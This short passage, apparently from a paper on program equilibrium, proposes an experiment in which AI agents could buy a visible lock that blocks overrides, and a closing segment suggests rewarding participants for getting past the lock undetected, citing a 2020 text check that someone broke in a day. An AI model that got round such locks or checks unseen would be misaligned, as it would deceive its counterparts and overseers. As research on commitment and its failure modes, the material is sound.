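A further experiment could test whether agents would choose to be bound. Before the programs read each other, each model could buy a lock that prevented overrides and was visible to the other program. If the programs cooperated only with locked copies, a player who expected the other to buy a lock would gain from buying one at any price below 2, as with the lawyers in the divorce example.

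The experimenter should then reward participants for bypassing the lock undetected. The clique's text check in 2020 looked sound, but someone with a reason to break it found a flaw after a day of trying.
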